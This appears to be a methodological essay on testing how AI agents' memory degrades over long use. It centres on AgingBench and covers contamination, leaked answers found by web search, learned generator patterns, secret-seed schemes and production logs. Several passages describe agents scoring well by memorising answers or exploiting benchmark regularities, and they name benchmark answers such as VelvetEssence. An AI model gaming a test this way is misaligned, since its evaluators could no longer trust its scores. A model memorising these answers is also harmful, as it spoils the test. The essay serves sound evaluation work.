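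OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same probe found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of faulty tasks. Engineers judged 34.1% of the 731 public tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The other 24.7% mostly penalise correct work. A model that failed all of these would score at most 75.3%, but the best result had reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them by meeting unstated requirements. They may have guessed those requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the fix.

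Contamination and faulty questions are therefore hard to distinguish using scores alone. Both problems also affect AgingBench's extension built on SWE-bench Verified issues.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web can find a benchmark's answers without having memorised them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and examined everything its searches returned. They recorded three levels of leak: links to pages that looked like benchmark material, pages containing the text of the question, and pages containing both the question and the answer.

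On MedMCQA, an older set that exam websites have copied widely, the searches returned the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). On the other five sets, the share ranged from 0.9% to 7.7%. A language model judged whether the search results contained the answer. On one set that people had also labelled, it found 83.3% of the leaks and had no false positives, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

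Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions for which no search led towards benchmark material (20.8%). If the figure comes from that gap, it is weak evidence, because the two groups contain different questions and a 4-point difference can easily arise by chance with only 77. The searches found the answer to just three of the 149 questions, which could raise the score by at most 2 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions for which no search led towards benchmark material than on the full set.

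MedMCQA allows a better estimate. When a search returned the answer but not a close copy of the question, the agent was right 97.5% of the time. It was right 84.4% of the time when searches found only links to benchmark-like pages, and 90.2% when they found no leak. If the agent would otherwise have answered between 84.4% and 90.2% of the leaked questions correctly, the leaks added 2 to 3 points to its overall score.

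Some agents may find many more leaked answers than others. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi Deep Research found answers for under 3% of that set.

An agent product that can browse the web could look up the question about the user's favourite cosmetics brand and find the paper by Zhu and colleagues, which prints both the question and the answer, VelvetEssence. Testers can guard against this by running the agent without internet access, or with access only to pages they have saved. This restriction does little harm to a test of memory.

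### What contamination does to an aging curve

A memorised answer needs no memory system, so it is as easy to give in session 50 as in session 8. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and uses them whenever the agent's memory fails. If those questions are otherwise typical, the measured score is

s(t) = c + (1 − c) × m(t)

where m(t) is the score the agent would get without contamination. Here is an invented agent whose memory declines quickly:

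| Session | No answers memorised | 20% memorised | 50% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Half-life | 31 sessions | 46 sessions | Infinite |

If a model has memorised half the answers, a 60-point drop is measured as a 30-point drop. Memorisation distorts the half-life even more, because the score can never fall below c, the fraction of answers memorised. If c is above 0.5, every memory system has an infinite measured half-life, including one that stores nothing.

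Contamination also makes memory systems look more alike. An agent can answer a memorised question without using its memory system, so if half the questions are memorised, a tester needs roughly twice as many histories to tell two systems apart.

The effect of contamination probably varies with the aging mechanism. If the memory contains a $450 travel budget but no dining budget, a model asked for the dining budget may well answer $450, even if it saw the correct answer, $309, in training. Memorised answers should therefore help most when the memory contains nothing that looks relevant, so contamination would hide compression aging more than interference aging.

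Contamination can even lower the score on facts that change. A model that memorised the coworking space's name from session 8 would give an outdated answer at session 200. The tester would mistake the error for revision aging, when the training data caused it.

### Running the test without a memory

To estimate c, the tester can ask the same questions with an empty memory. The score includes lucky guesses as well as memorised answers, and both need subtracting. The corrected score is

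m(t) = (s(t) − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This turns the 0.65 at session 50 in the table's last column back into 0.30. The tester should ask for a best guess, because a model that retrieves no memory may decline to answer even if it could answer correctly.

Zhu and colleagues report no such run for the revised version, but some of its results serve nearly the same purpose. By session 50, the "Consolidating" memory had lost nearly all the planted facts, so a model that had memorised the answers should have done better than the remaining facts allowed.

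| Model | Facts still in memory | Facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 12% | 7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 3% | 2% |
| claude-haiku-5.5 | 12% | 8% |

None of the three did. The surviving memory still contained competitors that could have misled the models, so this check is less sensitive than one with an empty memory. Even so, the result makes widespread memorisation of these answers unlikely. AgingBench already records, for every question, whether the fact is in memory and whether the answer is correct. A growing number of correct answers about missing facts would be a warning sign in any future model, provided the facts are missing from memory and not merely reworded there.

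Invented names help prevent contamination. The revised version uses names such as VelvetEssence and ZephyrBank, which are unlikely to appear in a model's general training data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) instead builds questions from real-world facts that changed after a model's training data ended. Those questions stop preventing contamination when the next model trains on newer text, whereas an invented fact stays out of training data until someone publishes it.

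Invented names aren't always hard to guess. A language model helped write AgingBench's content library, so a related model asked to name a cosmetics brand might come up with a name that is in the library. The first version combines invented amounts with real shops. If a template chose the boycotted shop from a list of five, a model with no memory would guess it a fifth of the time.

A tester who suspects memorisation can also replace VelvetEssence with a new name throughout the history and the answer key. An agent that relies on its memory should score about the same, while one that relies on its training will do worse. GSM-Symbolic applied the same idea to arithmetic.

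### Learning a generator's patterns

Research on video games showed the strengths and limits of fresh seeds well before language-model agents. In CoinRun, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2018, each seed produces a level of a simple platform game. Agents trained on a fixed set of fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

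Fresh levels thus exposed agents that had memorised old ones. But an agent that trains on enough levels does well on every new level from the same generator, and this is weak evidence that it could play a different game. In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far end of the level. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere and found that trained agents often ran past it to the end. The agents had learned a pattern specific to the generator, and testing them on more levels from the original program would not have revealed this.

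Developers now train language-model agents on generated tasks in a similar way, and the skills the agents learn can carry over to other tasks. Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, trained two small models on 12,000 generated tasks, which cost about $150 in fees. Both models improved on tool-use benchmarks written by other researchers, and they improved more when trained on more generated tasks.

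TRACE creates practice tasks for a particular benchmark. An agent first attempts the benchmark's tasks, and a language model compares the failures with the successes to identify missing skills. Another model then writes a seeded generator for each skill, keeping the benchmark's tools and rules. With an open Qwen model, Kang and colleagues raised the pass rate on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, by 15.3 percentage points to 48.2%, and on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points to 41%.

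A developer could apply the same method to AgingBench. They might find that the agent confuses the user's favourite brand with a neighbour's, then build a generator that produces thousands of practice histories about what users and their neighbours own. None of these histories would need to share a name with the real test. Some of what the agent learned would be useful to any user, since assistants should know which person prefers which brand, but the rest might help only on AgingBench.

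The revised version has several regularities that a model could learn. In the main experiments, all the facts behind the Lookup questions appear in the first eight sessions. Look-alike facts in later sessions are about other people. In the background conversations, the user never mentions a possession of their own that a question could ask about, so any such mention is probably test material. An agent trained on enough of these histories could record every such fact in the first eight sessions and never change those notes again. It would answer Lookup questions almost perfectly at session 50, but would be a poor assistant for someone who mentions a new allergy in session 9.

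Nothing suggests that any tested model does this, but a new timeline from the same generator would not catch it. The tester would have to change the pattern, for example by spreading the facts over all the sessions or by having the user mention many things that the questions don't cover.

### Tev's overlap check

Developers who train on generated tasks often check whether their training text overlaps with the test. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) report an unusually thorough check in *TEV*. They used seeded generators to build 1,170 training environments, each with its own files, task and hidden solution. The generators target seven areas of computing and mathematics covered by *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks.

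Training improved results on some test sets, though these are small. Of the 18 computing and mathematics tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, the number that a 27-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from three (17%) to five (28%). On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the generators did not target, the success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%.

Hu and colleagues then compared the instructions of all 1,170 training environments with those of the test tasks. No training instruction shared eight consecutive words with any test task. They also measured vocabulary similarity as the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For each test task, they found the most similar training instruction and, for comparison, the most similar other task in the same benchmark.

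| Test tasks | Most similar training instruction: median (maximum) | Most similar task in the same benchmark: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 0.22 (0.38) | 0.28 (0.34) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, selected tasks | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.24 (0.37) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, selected tasks | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.37) |

This is good evidence that the training instructions contain no copied test instructions. The training material is also closer to *Agents' Last Exam* than to Terminal-Bench, as expected from its design. One *Agents' Last Exam* task matches a training task more closely (0.38) than any two tasks in that benchmark match each other (0.34), although a close match is easier to find among 1,170 candidates.

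Word overlap can't show whether two tasks have the same solution. "My dining budget is $309 a month" and "I've decided to spend no more than $173 on restaurants" share no run of eight words, yet they prepare an agent for the same question. In one *Agents' Last Exam* task, the agent has to find out why a payment service keeps crashing, and Tev's generators include tasks on finding the causes of such incidents. The check would not flag a training environment that required the same steps in different words. It also compared only the instructions, not the data files the agent works on.

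Hu and colleagues state openly that their generators target this benchmark, and practising a relevant skill isn't cheating. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks look less like the training material, which suggests that it learned more than how to do well on one benchmark. The evidence for this comes from testing on tasks that the generators weren't built to imitate, and word overlap adds nothing to it. A benchmark of agent aging needs the same kind of test.

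### When a generated history becomes a fixed dataset

Zhu and colleagues intend developers to run new systems on the revised version's released timelines, so that they can easily compare their results with the published ones. But once generated timelines are public, a model can memorise their answers as easily as hand-written ones.

In the revised version, changing the settings does not solve this, because every configuration draws its facts from the same frozen library. A history with 200 sessions instead of 50, or with more competitors, can still contain VelvetEssence. New answers require new library content, whereas in the first version a new seed is enough if the generator is on.

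OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers password-protect published test files, and that developers filter out files containing a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material. Both measures reduce accidental exposure while barely affecting reproducibility. Neither stops a developer who wants to train on the test, and a canary in the released timelines doesn't help filter out new ones that somebody generates from the same code.

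### Secret seeds, new seeds, hashes and new templates

Stronger remedies make it harder for other people to repeat the test.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Secret seeds | Training on the exact test histories | Outsiders can't repeat the test or inspect its questions |
| New seeds for each evaluation | Reuse of answers from earlier tests | Scores from different dates come from different histories |
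| Published hash, seed disclosed later | An unnoticed change of seed by the organiser | Nobody can repeat the test until the disclosure |
| New templates | Use of patterns learned from the old templates | Old and new scores are no longer directly comparable |

A secret seed has to be long. If the code is public and the seed is a number below 1,000, a developer can generate all 1,000 possible workloads and train on every one. A random 38-digit seed makes this impossible.

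Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could find the ambiguous question about the "CDN Layer" in AgingBench's first version because they could read it, but a similar fault in a secret test might last for years. If a model runs on a provider's servers, the first test ends the secrecy, because the provider receives the whole history along with the questions. The provider may promise not to train on them, but the tester can't check. It is safest to treat a seed as public after using it to test a hosted model.

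Using new seeds for every evaluation solves that problem, but systems tested at different times then no longer share histories, so comparing them can take many more histories. The tester can avoid this by rerunning the old systems on the new histories, which is usually affordable with AgingBench. This is impossible once a provider withdraws the old model, and cached replies don't help because the new histories produce new requests.

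An organiser can make a secret seed easier to trust by publishing its hash before the test and the seed itself afterwards. A hash works like the checksum described earlier, and a suitable type makes it practically impossible to work backwards from the code to the data. Once the seed is published, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash, regenerate the histories and check the scores. The seed needs to be long here too, or a developer could try every possible seed until one gave the published hash.

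One loophole remains, because an organiser could try many seeds in private and publish the hash of whichever favours its own system. Adding a public random number that nobody knew in advance closes it:

```
before the test:  publish hash(generator version, configuration, secret seed)
afterwards:       wait for a public random number, such as a lottery draw
for the test:     workload seed = hash(secret seed, public number)
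after the test:   publish the secret seed
```

Once the organiser discloses the seed, the histories are public and need replacing before the next evaluation. The scheme delays reproducibility until then but preserves it, so it is the best general choice for a generator that can produce new histories from a seed. AgingBench's revised version would instead need a reserve of unpublished library content, and the organiser could publish a hash of that content.

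None of these measures stops a model from learning the generator's patterns. Only new templates do, and they bring back the problem of unequal difficulty. A lower score on new templates may mean that the model had learned the old ones, or simply that the new ones are harder. An older model whose training ended before the benchmark's release can help separate the two, as in this invented example:

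| | Released histories | New seeds, old templates | New seeds, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Newer model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The newer model loses 0.06 when the seeds change, which suggests that it had memorised some answers. It loses another 0.18 when the templates change, while the older model loses only 0.05 at that step, so about 0.13 of the newer model's loss probably comes from patterns it had learned. Its lead over the older model shrinks from 0.30 on the released histories to 0.11 on the new templates. The 0.13 estimate assumes that the new templates are harder by the same amount for both models, which is more plausible if the tester uses several older models and they all lose about the same.

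## How far generated histories represent real use

A generated history can be new to every model and still differ from anything a real user would produce. Zhu and colleagues chose a generator anyway because they think aging is hard to measure in records of real use, where many things change at once.

Suppose a company's records show that its support agent resolved 80% of cases in January and 60% in June. The agent's memory grew over those months, but customers may also have started to bring harder cases. If the agent always resolves 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, a drop in the share of easy cases from 75% to 25% would produce the same decline without any aging. A generator can keep the mix of cases constant, which rules out this explanation for a falling score.

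### How often users apply the pressure

A generator measures how well an agent copes with a given amount of pressure, but only records of real use can show how often that pressure occurs. An agent's accuracy in use depends on both:

accuracy in use = sum over all conditions of (share of questions asked in that condition × accuracy in that condition)

The earlier test of facts with 6 and 30 versions shows why the shares matter. On questions about the current value, simple retrieval scored 0.97 with 6 versions and 0.32 with 30, while full context scored 0.94 and 0.83. If a user asked only about facts with 6 or 30 versions, and 2% of the questions concerned the 30-version facts, retrieval would score 0.96 overall and full context 0.94. If half of them did, retrieval would drop to 0.65 and full context only to 0.89.

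The two systems tie when about 6% of questions concern the heavily revised facts. That figure is uncertain because the full-context test used few timelines and the three-point gap at 6 versions could be chance. But which system is the better choice still depends on the share of such questions, which the benchmark's designers set and nobody has measured in real use.

### Evidence that planted structure causes the same failures

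Control is only useful if the planted facts, changes and competitors make agents fail for the same reasons as in real use. In the first version of AgingBench, Zhu and colleagues support each scenario with published work, mostly surveys, descriptions of agent systems, or other benchmarks. For the multi-domain scenario, they cite LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a benchmark for in-car assistants. These references make it plausible that people use agents in these ways, but they are weak evidence about how often or why deployed agents fail.

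The first version also states an expectation that the mechanisms are "largely scale-invariant", meaning they work much the same way in short tests and long deployments. The revised version's statement of limitations omits this phrase. Both versions say the mechanisms still need checking against records from deployments lasting weeks.

Some outside evidence supports the idea that outdated memories do harm. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) added, reorganised and removed tools in a simulated shop, and gave agents either a full record or a summary of work done in an earlier version of the shop. For most models, having either one reduced tool calls but did not raise success, and sometimes lowered it. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full record but worse with the summary, perhaps because the summary made removed tools seem available. The study used no planted competing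 facts or memory questions, so the harm does not depend on AgingBench's format, although this was still a simulation.

Real use also has safeguards that a prewritten history lacks. A user who cares about a $309 dining budget will probably mention it more than once, and will correct an agent that gets it wrong. A coding agent that forgets a setting can often find it again in the project's files. AgingBench's conversations offer fewer chances to recover forgotten information, so they may exaggerate the practical harm of forgetting. But real users are often vague, and a preference like "we can't keep eating out like this" is harder to store than a dollar amount.

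The most direct test would be to assign several memory systems to real users at random, run them for a few months, and compare their ranking with the generator's. A generator that ranked the systems in the same order would pass, even if its absolute scores were wrong.

### Planted facts and the models that wrote them

In the revised version, Zhu and colleagues plant facts in conversations about the scenario's subject. One objection is that these facts may stand out. If a chat about pasta recipes includes a library membership number, a memory system may save the number because it seems out of place.

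The main defence of generated histories is that every system receives the same text, so comparisons can be fair even if the scores are too high. This holds only if conspicuous planted facts help all systems equally. A system that uses a language model to choose what to save would probably benefit more from them than one that stores the whole conversation. A tester could check whether the planted facts stand out by asking people, or a model, to pick out the planted exchange in each session. If they succeed much more often than chance, the planted exchanges need to blend in better.

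Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote and checked the content library with particular model families, which may favour some of the models that read it. A comparison of two memory systems that use the same model should be little affected, because any advantage applies to both, but a comparison of two models is less reliable.

To measure the advantage, a tester could have a second model family rewrite the library without changing the facts, and then test both families on both libraries. Here is an invented result:

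| | Library from family A | Library from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Model from family B | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Model A leads by 0.06 on its own family's library, and the two models tie on the other. If each family gains equally from its own library, that gain is 0.03, and Model A would lead by 0.03 without it. The item audits described earlier would not reveal such an advantage, because a question can be correct and still use wording that suits one family.

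### Packing 200 sessions into 50

Long histories take time and money to run. In one condition of the revised version, Zhu and colleagues pack the competing lookalikes from 200 sessions into 50. The obvious objection is that no real user mentions lookalikes that often.

Engineers who study aging in ordinary software use a similar shortcut. A web server that gradually leaks memory may take months to crash, too long for a laboratory test. In an accelerated test, engineers measure how quickly the server degrades at several higher loads, fit a relation between load and lifetime, and use it to estimate the lifetime at normal load. Matias and colleagues applied this method to a web server in 2010.

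A hypothetical server has 8,000 megabytes of spare memory and leaks 100 a day under normal load, so it fails after 80 days. In a test at 20 times the load, it fails after 4 days, and multiplying by 20 gives the correct lifetime. If the server also leaks 60 megabytes a day regardless of load, its true lifetime is 50 days. The test speeds up only the leak that depends on load, so the server lasts 3.9 days in the test and the predicted lifetime is 78 days.

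Both kinds of test therefore assume that the added stress speeds up the same process that causes failures in normal use, without leaving out another process or introducing a new one. They also assume that the relation between stress and time holds at normal stress levels.

Packing fits this assumption best for interference aging in a system that stores and searches every conversation, because the number of lookalikes matters there and the number of sessions may matter little. It fits worse for a memory that a model rewrites after every session. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of losing a given fact, 61% of facts would survive 50 rewrites but only 13% would survive 200. A history packed into 50 sessions would include all the lookalikes but miss most of this loss.

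Packing can also make a system lose facts it might have kept at the normal pace. If packing makes the sessions longer, the system may save a smaller share of each one, as Mem0 and MemU did in the earlier experiment with joined sessions.

A tester can check whether a short history can replace a long one by spreading the same competitors over 50, 100 and 200 sessions. If a memory system ends with the same accuracy each time, the short history is a reasonable substitute when testing that system. Extrapolating from a short run is riskier. GPT-4o's keyword score with the careful prompt held steady up to 50 sessions and collapsed by 100, and no curve fitted to the early scores would have predicted the drop.

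### Asking for an answer and asking for work

Most of the revised version's probes ask for a name or a number. Zhu and colleagues also turned some of them into tasks that require the same fact, and agents did worse on the tasks. For example, instead of asking "What is my dining budget?", a user might ask the agent to plan four dinners out this month. The question mentions the budget, which helps both the search and the model, whereas an agent given the task must first work out that a budget matters.

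Accuracy on direct questions is therefore a rough upper bound on how reliably an agent will use the same facts in its work, but whether the bound holds depends on how the tester grades the task. An agent that has forgotten the budget may still stay within it by planning four cheap dinners. In the first version's lifestyle scenario, agents hardly ever broke the user's rules even as the required values disappeared from their replies, so a tester who counted only broken rules would have scored agents higher on the tasks than on the questions.

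Question scores also do not limit the overall quality of an agent's work, much of which needs no memory. The first version's programming scenario measured both recall and the share of automated tests that the agent's code passed at the end:

| Model and product | Recall | Code tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 0.61 | 0.89 |
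| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0.64 | 0.67 |

GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 recalled facts about equally well but differed enormously in the code they wrote. Improving recall does not guarantee better work either. When Zhu and colleagues made Opus 4.7 reread its notes before each answer, its recall improved greatly, but its score on the code tests rose only from 0.65 to 0.70. It still did poorly in the last two sessions, after the project had moved its notes to a database. Reading the notes more carefully at that point could not repair code the agent had already written.

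### Stronger models and outdated values

The two versions of AgingBench seem to disagree about whether a stronger model reduces revision aging. In the first, Zhu and colleagues conclude that revision aging is a problem of representation and not simply of capacity, because larger models did not track running totals more accurately. The average error was 157 for Llama-3.1-8B, 124 for gpt-oss-120B and 227 for GPT-4o. In the revised version, they find that a stronger model reduces aging in an agent that has its full history or manages its own notes, but not in one that uses retrieval or a memory that consolidates its contents by rewriting them.

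The findings from the first version concern the error on running totals, while those from the revised version concern the stale-answer rate. An agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an agent that misses a $68 expense will get the total wrong but may still correctly report that the user has switched to a new coworking space.

In the first version's programming scenario, Zhu and colleagues also measured whether agents used the current version of a changed fact, which is a closer match to the stale-answer rate. In OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29 and GPT-4o scored 0.87. The Claude models in Claude Code scored between 0.94 and 1.00. So even in the first version, some stronger models handled replaced values much better, although GPT-5-mini scored only 0.75. The Claude results are hard to compare with the others because the Claude models ran in a different product.

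The memory systems also differ. The running-total results come from agents whose memory was a repeatedly rewritten summary, over roughly ten sessions, while the revised version tests ten memory systems over at least 50 sessions. "Stronger" also means different things in the two versions, because the first mostly compares models of different sizes and the revised one compares older models with newer ones.

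Presumably, a stronger model helps when it receives the necessary information but cannot recover what the memory system failed to keep or find. Values that require the whole history remain difficult in both versions. Even the revised version's full-context agent, which had access to every session, almost never counted 30 versions correctly.

The results do not show that newer models have overcome the first version's problem with running totals, or that the earlier conclusion was wrong. The first version's totals also varied so much between seeds that a real improvement with size could have gone unnoticed. To settle the question, a tester would have to run an old and a new model on the same running totals, with the same memory system and histories.

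### LongMemEval, LoCoMo and MemoryArena

Fixed datasets are an alternative to generators, but they can be synthetic too. Language models wrote most of the conversations in LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and people then edited or checked parts of the material. These datasets therefore share some of AgingBench's problems with realism.

LoCoMo tests whether a model can follow a long relationship between two speakers, mainly through questions about what happened and when. Zhu and colleagues found that its histories average only about 9,000 tokens. Most current models can read that much at once, so LoCoMo is not very demanding for an agent that keeps the whole history in its prompt.

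LongMemEval has 500 questions that test whether an assistant can find a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, use updated information, and decline to answer when the history contains no answer. Its standard histories average about 115,000 tokens, nearly three times the roughly 40,000 in a typical ten-session run of AgingBench's first version.

LongMemEval also has a version with about 500 sessions per history, most of them irrelevant to the question. Padding like this can make a fixed dataset very long, but it only adds text to search through, not changes to the facts or new questions about them. Each LongMemEval question is asked once, after the whole history, so a single score cannot show when the agent lost the information.

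MemoryArena is closer to ordinary work. It divides a task into 2 to 16 subtasks, with histories of 14,000 to 122,000 tokens. Later subtasks depend on earlier ones, so an agent has to use what it learned, not just repeat it. This makes a failure more meaningful but harder to explain, because an agent can remember everything it needs and still fail a late subtask. To draw an aging curve from these results, the tester would also have to show that the late subtasks are no harder than the early ones.

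### Eight linked Django issues

An extension of AgingBench uses eight real issues from Django, an open-source framework for building websites. Zhu and colleagues chose issues that affect the same database module across several releases. In each session, the agent works on one issue in a copy of the project from just before Django's developers fixed that issue.

Django's own tests check whether the agent solved the issue. Zhu and colleagues added tests that check whether the agent's code and notes still follow conventions from earlier sessions. According to AgingBench's documentation, these tests catch agents that pass Django's tests but break an earlier convention. AgingBench also upgrades software packages and the Python version to test maintenance.

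The real code makes each task realistic, but most of the evidence about memory comes from the added tests. Those tests are also planted structure, so the original objection still applies to the extension. The extension also covers only eight sessions of one project, and the documentation marks its sample result as not yet verified in the paper. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, whose contamination was discussed earlier, so an agent may remember a fix from training instead of from its notes.

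### Signals in production logs

Production logs avoid simulation entirely. AgingBench's software can read seven formats of agent logs, although its makers have tested the full procedure for extracting the data in only two. A log has no answer key, so the software looks for signs of each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Sign in the log | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The prompt fills more of the context window | A larger task |
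| Interference | The agent's choice of tools drifts from its early sessions | A new kind of work |
| Revision | The agent uses a value older than the latest one | A deliberate return to the old value |
| Maintenance | Behaviour changes after a model swap or a cleared history | Different work after the event |

According to the documentation, the revision and maintenance signals correspond fairly well to the scenario tests, while the compression and interference signals are indirect. The quality of the revision signal depends on what the log contains. If the log includes the results of the agent's tool calls, the software can detect that a newer value existed. If not, it looks for cases where the agent switched from one value to another and back. As a last resort, it searches the user's messages for English phrases that suggest a correction.

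If a log does not record which tasks succeeded, the software uses substitutes such as the change in average reply length to help estimate the damage from a maintenance event. This can produce false alarms, since a new model could write longer or shorter replies without doing worse work. For programming agents, the software can count a commit (a saved change to the code) soon after a reply as a success, but a person may have made that commit to repair the agent's work.

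Logs also miss users who give up. Someone who stops trusting an agent with a budget will stop asking it about the budget, so the worst failures disappear from later records. A rising success rate could mean users have learned which requests to avoid.

### Extending real environments by program

Some researchers start with an existing environment and let a program change or extend it. Li and colleagues built a shop from 1,000 real product listings, 50 invented users and 51 tools. Their system, ProEvolve, represents the tools and data as a graph. ProEvolve can add a capability such as paying in instalments, create a shortcut between existing data, or remove a tool. The graph records dependencies, so a change in one place leads to the necessary changes elsewhere.

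Li and colleagues produced 220 versions of the environments and 3,300 tasks from the shop and an airline-booking service. Automated tests ran every changed line of code. In the shop, 90.8% of these tests passed, and 96.0% of the versions had no defects in their tools. For the airline, 93.1% passed, but only 86.7% of the versions were free of such defects. About half of the failures came from mistakes in the tests rather than in the environment. Li and colleagues removed versions with faulty tools before making further changes.

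A language model also judged 200 sampled tasks and gave their difficulty an average of 5.00 out of 5, which suggests that it could not distinguish good calibration from adequate calibration. The agents' results are better evidence of calibration, since GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the steps in easy tasks and 62% in hard ones.

Li and colleagues describe comparisons between versions as counterfactual, meaning the comparisons isolate the effect of one change. But the researchers draw new tasks for each version. GPT-5's success rate was 0.56 in the original shop and 0.45 after tools were removed, and some of that difference may come from the tasks. Reusing tasks that are possible in both versions would better isolate the effect of the change.

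Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, found that generated tasks can require far fewer turns than they appear to. They studied tasks in which an agent types commands into a terminal. They told the agent how many turns it had, stopped it at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit at which either of two models succeeded. Of the 296 generated tasks that at least one model solved, 278 (94%) needed three turns or fewer. In one dataset, the published average was 16.3 turns, but the median task needed only one.

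This figure excludes the roughly 300 generated tasks that the main model did not solve, which may be longer. About 90% of the solved tasks from two human-curated datasets also needed at most three turns, so the problem is not unique to generated tasks.

The number of sessions in an aging test can overstate how much of the history an agent has to use. In a 200-session history, the answer to a question may depend on one sentence in session 4. An agent that saves that sentence doesn't need the other 199 sessions, although it does have to ignore them. A tester could report how many sessions each answer depends on along with the length of the history.

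Huang and colleagues then made longer tasks in real software. An AI agent carries out one part of a task, writes the instructions and checks for it, and starts the next part from the resulting state. Each part includes at least one step where the usual approach fails. Replaying the reference solution in a clean copy of the software shows that the task is possible. When they removed the difficult step, the checks correctly failed in 99.0% of cases, and the next part of the task also failed in 84.2%.

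Huang and colleagues obtained 105 tasks for about $1.08 each, excluding the cost of testing models on them. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded in 47% of its runs. A successful replay shows that the task's author could solve it, but not that the instructions are clear to anyone else. They reduce this risk by requiring the instructions to include every name and file path that the checks rely on.

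These tasks have three to six parts in one continuous session, so they do not measure aging as they stand. A tester could end the session after each part and let the agent keep only its notes. The agent could still inspect the software to rediscover what it had forgotten, as a real system administrator would.

### Choosing a source of histories

| | Fixed datasets | Generators | Hybrids | Production logs |
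|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Often 9,000 to 122,000 tokens, more with padding | Up to 200 sessions in AgingBench | Four versions, six task parts or eight issues in these examples | As long as people use the agent |
| Control | Low without careful editing | High | Moderate, since tasks may change too | Very low |
| Answer quality | People can check every item | Computed answers, with some flawed questions and rules | Tests in working software, which can also be faulty | No answer key |
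| Realism | Mixed, often with simulated conversations | Limited by what the designers plant | Existing software or data with invented tasks or changes | High for the users recorded |
| Contamination | High risk after publication | New content helps, but patterns remain | New tasks help, but models may know the software | Low while the logs stay private |
| Cost | High to write, low to reuse | $1 to $18 per system and model on 18 timelines | About $1 to generate a task in one project, more to run it | Low to collect, high to label and make private |

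Logs and generators can make up for each other's weaknesses. A company can count from its logs how often users change a fact, how many similar entries they create, and how many sessions pass before they need something again, then set the generator's pressure knobs to match. When comparing simple retrieval with full context, for example, it would want to know whether more or less than about 6% of its users' questions involve heavily revised facts, and it can count those questions without an answer key.
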